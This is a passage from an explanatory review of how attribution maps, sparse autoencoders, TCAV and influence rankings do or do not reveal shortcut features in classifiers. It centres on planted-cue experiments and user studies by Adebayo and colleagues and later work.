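# Detecting Shortcut Features with Attribution Methods and with Sparse Feature Circuits

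## Shortcuts, attribution maps and sparse features

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a model's training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For example, a neural network might be trained to grade arthritis from knee X-rays on the Kellgren and Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, using a training set in which the X-rays of Grade 2 knees also carry a small printed tag from one hospital. Training strengthens whatever pattern lowers the network's error, and a printed tag is much easier to detect than a worn joint, so the network may learn to output Grade 2 whenever the tag is present. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built models of this kind. They had in mind an engineer who receives such a model shortly before a hospital starts to use it and hasn't been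 told about the tag. Two kinds of tools might help her. Attribution methods score the parts of the X-ray by their effect on the output, and sparse autoencoders break the network's internal activity into units that a person can inspect and switch off.

A cue is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a tag, a blurred background or a pronoun in a biography. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task, and Adebayo and colleagues leave that decision to domain experts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) instead defines a shortcut as a learned decision rule that one does not expect to hold once the data shift slightly. The two definitions usually agree, and the hospital tag is a shortcut under both, but they can differ. For example, some film-review classifiers largely ignore the text of a review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of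 10". That rule is useless for reviews without a rating, so it is a shortcut under the second definition. It is hardly one under the first, because the rating is surely related to what the reviewer thought.

A shortcut is unknown if the person inspecting the model has neither been told about it nor guessed it. A tag can therefore be unknown to a volunteer inspecting the model even though the researchers who pasted it onto the training images know about it.

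### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on examples it did not see in training. They mostly get these examples by setting aside part of the same collection, so the tag marks Grade 2 knees there too. A model that looks only for the tag then gets every Grade 2 test case right, as would a model that had learned the anatomy perfectly, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two. If anything, the model that relies on the tag will look better, because the tag is unambiguous, while real Grade 2 joints can be hard to tell from Grades 1 and 3.

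A test set with no tags in it may not help either. Bastings and colleagues planted invented tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in some of the training texts of sentiment and toxicity classifiers, so that the tokens determined the label wherever the planted rule applied. On ordinary test texts without these tokens, the classifiers scored at most 0.6 percentage points lower on average than classifiers trained on the original data. On test texts where the planted tokens alone determined the label, they scored at least 99.7%, while the classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The classifiers with the shortcut had learned the task as well, and the ordinary test set measured only the task.

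The tag is exposed by disambiguating data, which are labelled examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, such as a healthy knee with the tag or a Grade 2 knee without it. Such examples may not exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the inputs for different classes sometimes come from different sources. If every Grade 2 X-ray came from the hospital that prints the tag, resampling would never produce an untagged one.

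### Attribution methods

An attribution method scores each part of a single input, meaning each pixel in an image or token in a text, for its effect on one of the model's outputs. Together, the scores form an attribution map. For the knee model, the output would be the score for one grade, and the engineer hopes that the Grade 2 map for a tagged X-ray will be brightest over the tag.

The simplest such score is the input gradient, the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps tend to look speckled. To reduce this, SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradients. Adebayo and colleagues used 50 copies, with noise whose standard deviation was 15% of the range of the input values.

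The gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output, and averaging over small amounts of noise does not fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, compared with 0 at x = 0, so x accounts for all of the output, yet the gradient is 0. Similarly, if a tag has already pushed the Grade 2 score to its maximum, making the tag slightly fainter does not change the score, so the gradient is 0 even though the tag decided the grade.

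Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by adding up gradients along the whole way from an empty input to the real one. The empty input is the baseline x′, often a black image, or a vector of zeros for text. The score of input part i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

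where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property with the name completeness.

Suppose x₁ is the strength of the tag, x₂ is the wear of the joint, and the model computes F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the same saturating function with a second input. The baseline is (0, 0), and the X-ray has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. On the straight line between them the inputs are 2α and α, so their sum, 3α, reaches the ceiling of 1 at α = 1/3. Both partial derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each integral is 1/3. The tag therefore scores 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and the joint 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. The scores add up to 1, which is F(2, 1) − F(0, 0), whereas the plain gradient at (2, 1) is zero for both inputs. On a real network, one replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to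 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output.

Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), any pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline scores exactly zero, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, a black mark therefore scores zero even if it determines the model's diagnosis, although a white tag can score highly.

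The choice of path also affects the scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that scores from any other path between baseline and input also satisfy completeness, so the fact that a map's scores add up is no evidence that it is the right map. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Even so, averaging over several paths provides alternatives to the straight line. For F = min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline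 of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from game theory, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Experiments on shortcuts also often use guided backpropagation and LIME. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient, but on the backward pass it lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts masked out, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to those outputs. It uses the linear model's coefficients as scores.

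Attribution methods define "effect" in so many ways that they can be expected to disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects, that is, as what would happen if someone changed the input. Even then, a map shows only where in the image the score comes from, so an engineer still has to work out which property of that region the model responds to.

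### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from the inside of the model. As a network processes an input, each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers x. Reading these numbers one at a time rarely works. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

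$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each v_i is a direction of length 1, the same for every input. The number f_i(x) is the strength of that direction in this activation, and it is usually zero for most directions. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. A sparse feature, also called a latent, is one direction v_i together with its activation f_i. Marks and colleagues studied the small language model Pythia-70M and gave each dictionary 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers. In the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer, an average of 54 to 108 sparse features were active at once, depending on the layer.

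The sparsity comes from the training objective, which is to minimise the size of the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the f_i. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Suppose an activation is the pair (3, 4). The SAE can reconstruct it exactly from the two axis directions with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, or from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, at a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If (3, 4) occurs often, perhaps because it is how the network represents a hospital tag, the lower penalty favours giving it its own direction. The objective does not measure whether directions are meaningful, so whether they correspond to anything a person would recognise is an empirical question.

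The error term ε(x) keeps the equation exact. Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1–15% of the variance of the activations, though the figure for one attention layer in their own evaluation is 17%. They include it in their analysis as a separate component, but people cannot interpret it. If part of a shortcut is in ε(x), inspecting the sparse features will not reveal that part, and switching them off will not remove it.

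The directions an SAE finds are unlabeled, so a person has to label them. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a given sparse feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. For an image model, the same is done with images. Marks and colleagues also list the words whose probability changes most when they turn the sparse feature off. One of their features was active on words about women in biographies of women and raised the probability of "husband" and "née". Another was active on "nurse" and "RN".

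Labelling takes judgement, and its quality varies. When the same researchers asked people to rate how interpretable such units were on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly chosen sparse features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, not a random sample of the public. They often mislabelled a unit by giving its topic ("text about politics") and overlooking its grammatical role ("plural nouns"). Such a label could lead the engineer to investigate the wrong cue.

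### Ablations and probes

Ablating a unit means setting its activation to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and then running the rest of the network. Ablating a sparse feature removes f_i(x)v_i from the sum above and leaves the other terms, including the error, unchanged. If the Grade 2 score collapses on tagged X-rays when one sparse feature is ablated, the network was using that sparse feature on those images. This is a causal finding, which Sarpong and Commey say attribution scores seldom support. Zero is a natural value for a sparse feature because it is off on most inputs. A neuron has no such default value, and Marks and colleagues set neurons to their average in their classifier experiment. Ablating thousands of units one by one is slow, so they first estimate every unit's effect with gradients, then keep the units with the strongest effects, and the links between them, as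 a sparse feature circuit.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Given X-rays labeled "tag" and "no tag", one could train a probe to predict the tag from some layer of the knee model. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the layer carries information about the tag. As Sawant and Krejčí caution, that does not explain how the model uses the information, and the knee model might well not use it at all. A probe can also be the classifier under investigation. Marks and colleagues, for example, look for shortcuts in a profession classifier that is itself a probe on top of a frozen language model.

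### Detecting, naming and removing

Saying that a method "finds shortcuts" can mean that it detects that a model uses a shortcut, names the shortcut, or removes it. The engineer has detected a shortcut when she has good reason to think the model relies on something it should not, even if she cannot tell what. Attribution maps that look wrong to a radiologist might give her such a reason. To name the shortcut, she needs a description specific enough to test, such as "the printed tag". She can easily test that one by pasting the tag onto X-rays of healthy knees and counting how many the model moves to Grade 2. To remove the shortcut, she has to change the model so that it still grades knees but the tag no longer affects its answer.

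Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. An attribution map may help her find the tag, but it does not fix the model. Retraining on X-rays from twenty hospitals might stop the model from relying on the tag without anyone noticing that it ever had.

Detection and removal also need different measurements. Detection is measured by whether people, or a statistic, can distinguish a model with the shortcut from one without it. For removal, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the classifier handles worst. If 95% of the Grade 2 knees in a test set have the tag, and the model gets all of these right and all the untagged ones wrong, its accuracy on Grade 2 is 95% but its worst-group accuracy is 0. A repair that raises worst-group accuracy is a good one, but this measure doesn't show whether anyone could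 have identified the tag.

### What the investigator may know beforehand

How hard any of this is depends heavily on what the engineer starts with. Five things make a difference.

1. The identity of the cue. If she already suspects the tag, she can paste it onto other images or train a probe for it, and the job becomes one of confirmation.
2. Inputs that contain the cue. A map can highlight a tag only on an X-ray that has one. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must also explain the class that goes with the cue, here Grade 2. Failing that, she has to notice something odd in the maps of untagged X-rays.
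3. Disambiguating data, or labels for the cue. Either allows her to measure worst-group accuracy or to retrain, and somebody must have known what to collect or label.
4. Enough grasp of the task to recognise an irrelevant cue when she sees it. SHIFT, the procedure in which Marks and colleagues have a person read through a classifier's circuit and ablate the sparse features that do not belong, rests on this. They present it as working without disambiguating labels and without advance knowledge of the cue. The person must still know that gender is beside the point when the question is somebody's profession. A printed tag is an easy call of this sort, and a faint difference in image texture between two scanners would be a harder one.
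5. A clean model for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues trained "normal" models and confirmed that these ignored the planted cues. Outside the laboratory such a model is hard to come by, since certifying that a model ignores a cue requires testing for that cue by name, which brings back the first item.

In each experiment in the following sections, the investigator gets some of these five but not the others, and what the result shows depends on which ones. A method that works only after someone has pointed to the tag may help confirm a suspected shortcut, but it has not found an unknown one.

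## Testing attribution on hospital tags and blur that users were not told about

To find out whether the engineer could discover the tag, Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a shortcut and others not to, then measured how similar the two groups' attribution maps were. In a separate user study, they asked 200 people to judge models with the help of explanations, and warned only some of them about shortcuts. They conclude that such explanations can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it, but do not reveal one she hasn't thought of. The map measurements support this conclusion less well than the researchers suggest, so it depends heavily on the user study.

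### Models with a planted shortcut

The researchers planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur over the background. They call the tag and stripes visible and the blur non-visible. A person can see the blur, but it doesn't add an object to notice. Each cue covers a known part of the image, so the researchers could draw the map that an ideal attribution method would produce for a model relying on that cue.

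They used three datasets. The hand X-rays come from a 2017 challenge on estimating bone age, with 12,282 training images in five classes from infancy to post-puberty. The knee X-rays, with 5,778 training images, are labeled with the arthritis grades, and the dog photographs show ten breeds. In each dataset, a cue appears in only one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto all the training X-rays of pre-pubescent hands, so in training it always indicated pre-puberty. In the knee dataset, the cue appeared only on Grade 2 X-rays. They trained a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a much deeper standard network, and averaged results over five models with different random starting weights.

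Training on such images makes a shortcut likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the researchers checked each model with a spurious score. For a model f, a cue c and the class j that goes with the cue, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\arg\max f(x^{c}) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\big]$$

where x is an image without the cue and x^c is the same image with the cue added. Suppose a model assigns 160 of the 200 test hands to some class other than pre-puberty. The researchers paste the tag onto those 160 and run the model again. If it now outputs pre-puberty for 150 of them, its score is 150/160, or about 0.94. The other 40 hands don't count, because the model already called them pre-pubescent and the tag had nothing left to change.

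A model is "spurious" in this experiment if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A model that scores 0.5, which would misjudge half of the tagged patients from other classes, belongs to neither group. The results below therefore do not cover shortcuts of intermediate strength, which may well be common in practice.

### Comparing the maps

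With both kinds of model in hand, the researchers defined measures that differ in which model and which input each one compares.

| Measure | Map under test | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | Spurious model, image with the cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | The map points to the shortcut |
| CCM (cause for concern) | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, image without the cue | The map gives no warning |
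| FAM (false alarm) | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, image with the cue | An innocent model looks guilty |
| FAM-GT | Normal model, image with the cue | Ideal map that marks only the cue | An innocent model looks guilty |

K-SSD applies when an engineer suspects the tag and looks at a tagged X-ray, while the CCM applies when the engineer has only untagged X-rays and must notice something odd in the attribution maps for those images.

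Similarity here means the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this rather generous scale by noting that unrelated images score below 0.00023 if they are random noise and below 0.005 if they are natural images.

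These are the results for bone age. The paper gives no FAM-GT values for the blur.

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
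| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An engineer who suspects the tag would see it highlighted in the attribution map. K-SSD is 0.65 to 0.67 for three of the methods and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. Agreement is weaker on knees, where the same three methods score 0.47 to 0.51, and stronger on dogs, where they score 0.71 to 0.79.

Attribution maps can also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. Normal models' maps of tagged hands match the ideal "tag only" map at 0.46 to 0.61. On dogs, this test barely distinguishes normal models from spurious ones, and with the plain gradient, the normal models' maps match the tag better, at 0.76 versus 0.71. With SmoothGrad on knees, normal models score 0.48 and spurious models 0.49. In these settings, a highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the model relies on it.

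This weakens even the favourable half of the conclusion. A practitioner who follows Adebayo and colleagues' advice and computes an attribution map of a tagged input for the class associated with the tag can still mistake a normal model for one that relies on the tag. And if she already suspects the tag and can paste it onto X-rays, she can compute the spurious score, which measures the model's reliance directly, without a map.

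Guided backpropagation has the highest value on every measure for the tag, including those where a high value is bad. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this family produce much the same map whatever the weights in the network's upper layers are, so guided backpropagation may trace the tag's outline because the tag has sharp edges. If so, it would do well on K-SSD, but it would also trace the tag for a model that had learned only anatomy.

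### Bright marks attract attribution anyway

The false alarms do not seem to be limited to these datasets. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs in three versions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help predict the animal. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

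The attribution maps barely reflected this. On watermarked test images, five methods, including integrated gradients, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of the average pixel, whichever version the model came from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or meaningless during training explained 2% to 3%. Models trained without any watermarks gave watermarks the most importance.

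Clark and colleagues then recoded the images so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, which leaves the picture unchanged. With this encoding, adding a watermark lowered the importance that two of the methods assigned to the watermarked area. The same happened with integrated gradients for the models trained on watermarked images. This is consistent with integrated gradients favouring bright pixels when the baseline is black. A white tag may therefore be highlighted on such a map mostly because it is white.

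The comparison with the hospital tag is imperfect because Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their maps show general importance rather than evidence for one class. A watermark on 80% of dogs is also a weaker shortcut than a tag on every pre-pubescent hand. Their figure of 2% to 3% may understate how much the maps of a strongly dependent model would stand out. The FAM-GT values suggest that such maps would stand out somewhat on hands and hardly at all on dogs.

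### The blur

The maps do not reveal the blur even to an engineer who knows to look for it. K-SSD is 0.13 to 0.21 on hands and at most 0.35 on any dataset. The scores could be low partly because of the measure. The ideal map for a blur covers the whole background, so a speckled map that marked only some of the background would score low even if what it marked was correct.

The appendix also contains an unexplained inconsistency. A separate table for the bone-age blur model lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 under the heading "SISM-GT", which the paper does not define. If SISM-GT means the similarity between the spurious model's maps of blurred images and the ground truth, it is the same quantity as K-SSD, yet its values are much higher than those in the K-SSD table. The main text uses the lower values, and the paper's conclusion that blur escapes detection depends on them.

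Clark and colleagues also failed with a cue that had no outline, which is one reason to believe the low values. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicles. The resulting models relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. To help the attribution methods, the researchers encoded every image with lightness as a separate channel, which they could do only because they knew the cue. Even so, for four of the five methods, the importance of that channel depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on whether the model had learned the shortcut.

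### Does a CCM of 0.37 mean that nobody would notice?

The engineer in the original story does not know about the tag, so she cannot use K-SSD. The CCM is the measure that applies to her. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that attribution maps do not indicate an unknown shortcut, but most of their scores do not clearly support this. By their own definition, an alert is unlikely when the CCM is *high*. For three of the four methods, it is 0.35 to 0.39 on tagged-hand models, which is weak similarity on their scale. The maps of the spurious and normal models therefore differ a good deal, even on X-rays without a tag, which is encouraging if taken at face value. The CCM for the blur is lower still, at 0.24 to 0.29, which oddly suggests that an unsuspecting engineer should notice the blur more easily than the tag. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75 for the tag, clearly fits the conclusion.

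The best candidate explanation for why users can notice nothing even when the CCM is low is that an engineer has only one model and sees only its map. She can't compare it with the map that a normal model would have produced, so the difference helps her only if her map looks wrong by itself. The CCM therefore seems able only to count against a method, since a high CCM is enough to show that the method will fail her but a low one doesn't show that it will succeed. It doesn't count against three of the four methods.

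Random variation might also account for the low values, because two normal models with different starting weights will not produce identical maps. If the similarity between their maps is typically 0.37, the tag does not explain the difference between a spurious and a normal model, and there was no effect of the tag to notice. A typical similarity of 0.8 would mean that the tag has changed the maps considerably. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind and could have computed this figure, but they report only the similarity of random images, which is the wrong comparison for two maps of the same hand.

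They do point out that FAM is usually higher than CCM, and infer that the methods are more prone to false alarms than to useful warnings. This comparison doesn't replace the missing baseline, because FAM compares maps of tagged images, and if both maps trace the same tag, they will look more alike for that reason alone. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) also raise the missing baseline in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, and report that a trained classifier can often tell the two kinds of map apart where a person sees no difference.

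The similarity scores therefore don't settle the question. If people find nothing wrong with single maps from a spurious model, the conclusion holds whatever the CCM is, and the only way to find out is to ask them. Adebayo and colleagues did this in a user study, which included two other kinds of explanation as well as attribution maps.

### Concepts and training images

One of these is TCAV, which tests whether a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses. She collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and runs them through the model along with other images. The weights of a probe that separates the two sets of activations at some layer l give a direction v_c that stands for the concept. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image x, is then

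$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_c$$

where f_l(x) is the activation at layer l and h_{l,k} computes the score of class k from it. A positive value means that moving the activation a little towards "tag" raises the class score. For bone age, Adebayo and colleagues used six clinical concepts, among them the wrist, the radius and the ulna, with 325 images for each concept and annotations by a radiologist. They trained each probe 100 times to guard against flukes.

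When they tested the planted cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. When they compared only the clinical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish spurious models from normal ones for any of the three cues. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but TCAV only scores the concepts a user chooses to test, so someone who tests the wrist and the ulna gets no score for a tag she didn't think to test.

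A variant called ACE is meant to remove this requirement by cutting images into segments and using the segments as concepts. The tag would have to be its own segment, but in the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated it in only 25% of examples. The segmentation was also ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other method ranks training images by their influence on a single prediction. Roughly, it estimates how much the model's error on a test image x_t would change if training image x_i had more weight:

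$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here ℓ is the training loss, θ are the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a linear model trained to imitate the network (the two models' outputs correlated at 0.87).

For a test image with the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained that cue if the model was spurious. A user who picked a tagged X-ray and noticed tags on all the influential images would detect the shortcut. But she might well notice instead how many top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, which is a common check on these rankings. That share also rose in spurious models, so she would have more confidence in the worse model. For example, if a model groups tagged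 images together and every tagged training image shows a pre-pubescent hand, its ranking for a tagged pre-pubescent hand will score well on this check.

### What 200 people recommended

The participants judged a dog breed classifier. Thirty were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. Dogs are a sensible choice for such a group because most people know that a printed tag is not part of a dog, while few know what belongs in a hand X-ray.

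Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a blinded group or to an informed group, and explicitly told the informed group about potential shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control condition showed only the model's predictions. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. These are the median ratings:

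| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant conditions. They presumably refer to tests comparing mean ratings with the control, which would explain how a condition can differ significantly from the control when both have a median of 4.

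If an explanation works, people should become less willing to recommend the spurious model. Blinded participants without explanations gave it a 4, so its predictions alone did not deter them from recommending it. With any of the three explanations, the blinded median fell to 3, the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues correctly say that blinded participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model with any of the methods, but the drop suggests that the explanations had some effect.

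It is harder to judge whether the effect had anything to do with the shortcut. Participants with influence rankings gave the normal model a 3 too, so that explanation seems to have made them cautious about models in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, only the spurious model lost a point and the normal model kept its 4, so perhaps some of the blinded participants did see something odd. But the informed control group, which had no explanations, rated the spurious model one point above the normal one, so a one-point gap in the right direction is weak evidence that participants noticed the shortcut.

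The informed group's results are more surprising. The SmoothGrad users' median rating for the spurious model stayed at 3 even when they knew about possible shortcuts. Only the informed TCAV users' median fell to 2, which can fairly be called a rejection. TCAV labels each score with a name, so a participant who has heard about the cue can look it up, whereas a SmoothGrad user still has to decide whether a bright patch is bright enough to matter. The high FAM values on dogs suggest that this decision is hard, perhaps impossible.

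A recommendation rating also doesn't measure whether a user detected the shortcut, since she may choose 3 because she has spotted the tag or because a speckled map makes her uneasy. So the study measures whether explanations would have stopped a bad model from going into use, and it finds that for blinded users they probably wouldn't have.

### Whether the finding has held up

An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that the inventors of LIME deliberately trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Participants saw ten of its predictions and said whether they would trust the model, then saw explanations of the same ten. Their trust went down, as the inventors had intended. But the classifier had only two classes, and its bias was obvious. Snow is familiar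 and easy to name, so a map that highlights the snow and not the wolf needs little interpretation.

Results with less obvious cues have been worse. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies with attribution maps, notes that the maps do not always let people recognise whether a model relied on the object or on a forbidden cue such as a caption. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* casts some doubt on TCAV's success. Its 240 participants had to work out for themselves which attributes of synthetic images a biased model used. Those who compared inputs with the model's predictions did better than those who had concept-based explanations. TCAV's advantage in the dog study may therefore depend on users having been told which concept to check.

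*Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test. They trained a fair face-recognition model on balanced synthetic data, and two biased models on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. Forty participants each completed 32 trials comparing attribution maps from these models. When the biased model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly above chance. Their confidence was unrelated to which model was fair.

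Unlike the engineer, these participants always had a clean model for comparison. If the CCM's only problem were that users can't see the other map, showing both maps should have helped, but it did not. However, the bias consists of poses missing from the training data for one group, so no single picture contains anything to highlight. In that respect it is more like the blur than the tag. The sample was also small, at 40 people.

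Larger or more successful studies have tended to tell participants what to look for. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts on models that approve or refuse loans. Clearer displays of attribution scores made people perceive more bias and trust the models less. However, these models take tables as input, so every score was labelled with the name of its input, such as age, and the questionnaire asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors. In the small human audit in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), some attribution methods helped people considerably, but they knew what to look for because they were asked how much a text classifier's prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Participants in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) were told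 less. Their instructions explain what shortcuts are, give the wolf in the snow as an example, and ask them to mark any concept that seems irrelevant, but do not name the shortcut.

Radiologists might do better than the participants in the dog study, since they know what a sensible map of a hand should emphasise, but the evidence on doctors is indirect. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. Nobody had planted a shortcut in that model, so the experiment shows only that the maps added little to ordinary diagnosis.

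On balance, the evidence supports the modest claim that attribution maps do not reliably lead people to a shortcut they have not been told about. Newer results are consistent with this, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the decisive comparison, in which blinded and informed people judge the same models with the same maps. The stronger claim, that the maps are useless to a blinded user, rests on a few medians that differ by one point.

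## Finding shortcuts by comparing many attribution maps

The participants in the dog study judged a model from maps of single images, and blinded participants did not clearly reject the spurious model. Its maps may have contained no evidence of the shortcut, or evidence too faint for a person to see. A computer that compares thousands of maps might still detect faint evidence. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to distinguish the maps of models with a shortcut from those of models without one, and on one dataset it was almost always right. However, the classifier learned from models whose shortcuts the researchers had planted, so an engineer who doesn't know about the tag could not build one like it. She could instead compare many maps from her own model, but the methods for doing so need either a person to interpret the result or labels for the suspected cue.

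### Training a classifier to read the maps

The models in this experiment had to name the shape in simple computer-generated images from two standard collections, dSprites (flat white shapes on black) and 3dshapes (solid objects in coloured rooms). Cardozo and colleagues planted one of three cues in the images of one class: a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 clean ones, all from different starting weights. They computed maps for images the models had not seen in training, trained the classifier on the maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the maps from the other 30 of each kind.

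The Explainer Divergence Score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on the test maps, and guessing gives 0.5. Since the test maps come from models the classifier did not see in training, it cannot succeed by memorising the quirks of individual models. A high EDS therefore requires a difference larger than the random variation between models. The CCM did not account for this variation.

The score has a basis in information theory. Let X₁ be the distribution of maps from models with the shortcut, and X₀ the distribution of maps from clean models. The lowest loss that any classifier could achieve, measured in bits, is

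$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(X_0, X_1)$$

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no map could come from both. Real classifiers often fall too far short of this ideal for their loss to be a good estimate of the divergence, which is why the researchers report accuracy. A score near 0.5 is therefore only weak evidence that the maps contain nothing, because a better classifier might have found something.

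These are the scores for integrated gradients:

| Dataset and cue | All images | Shortcut class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
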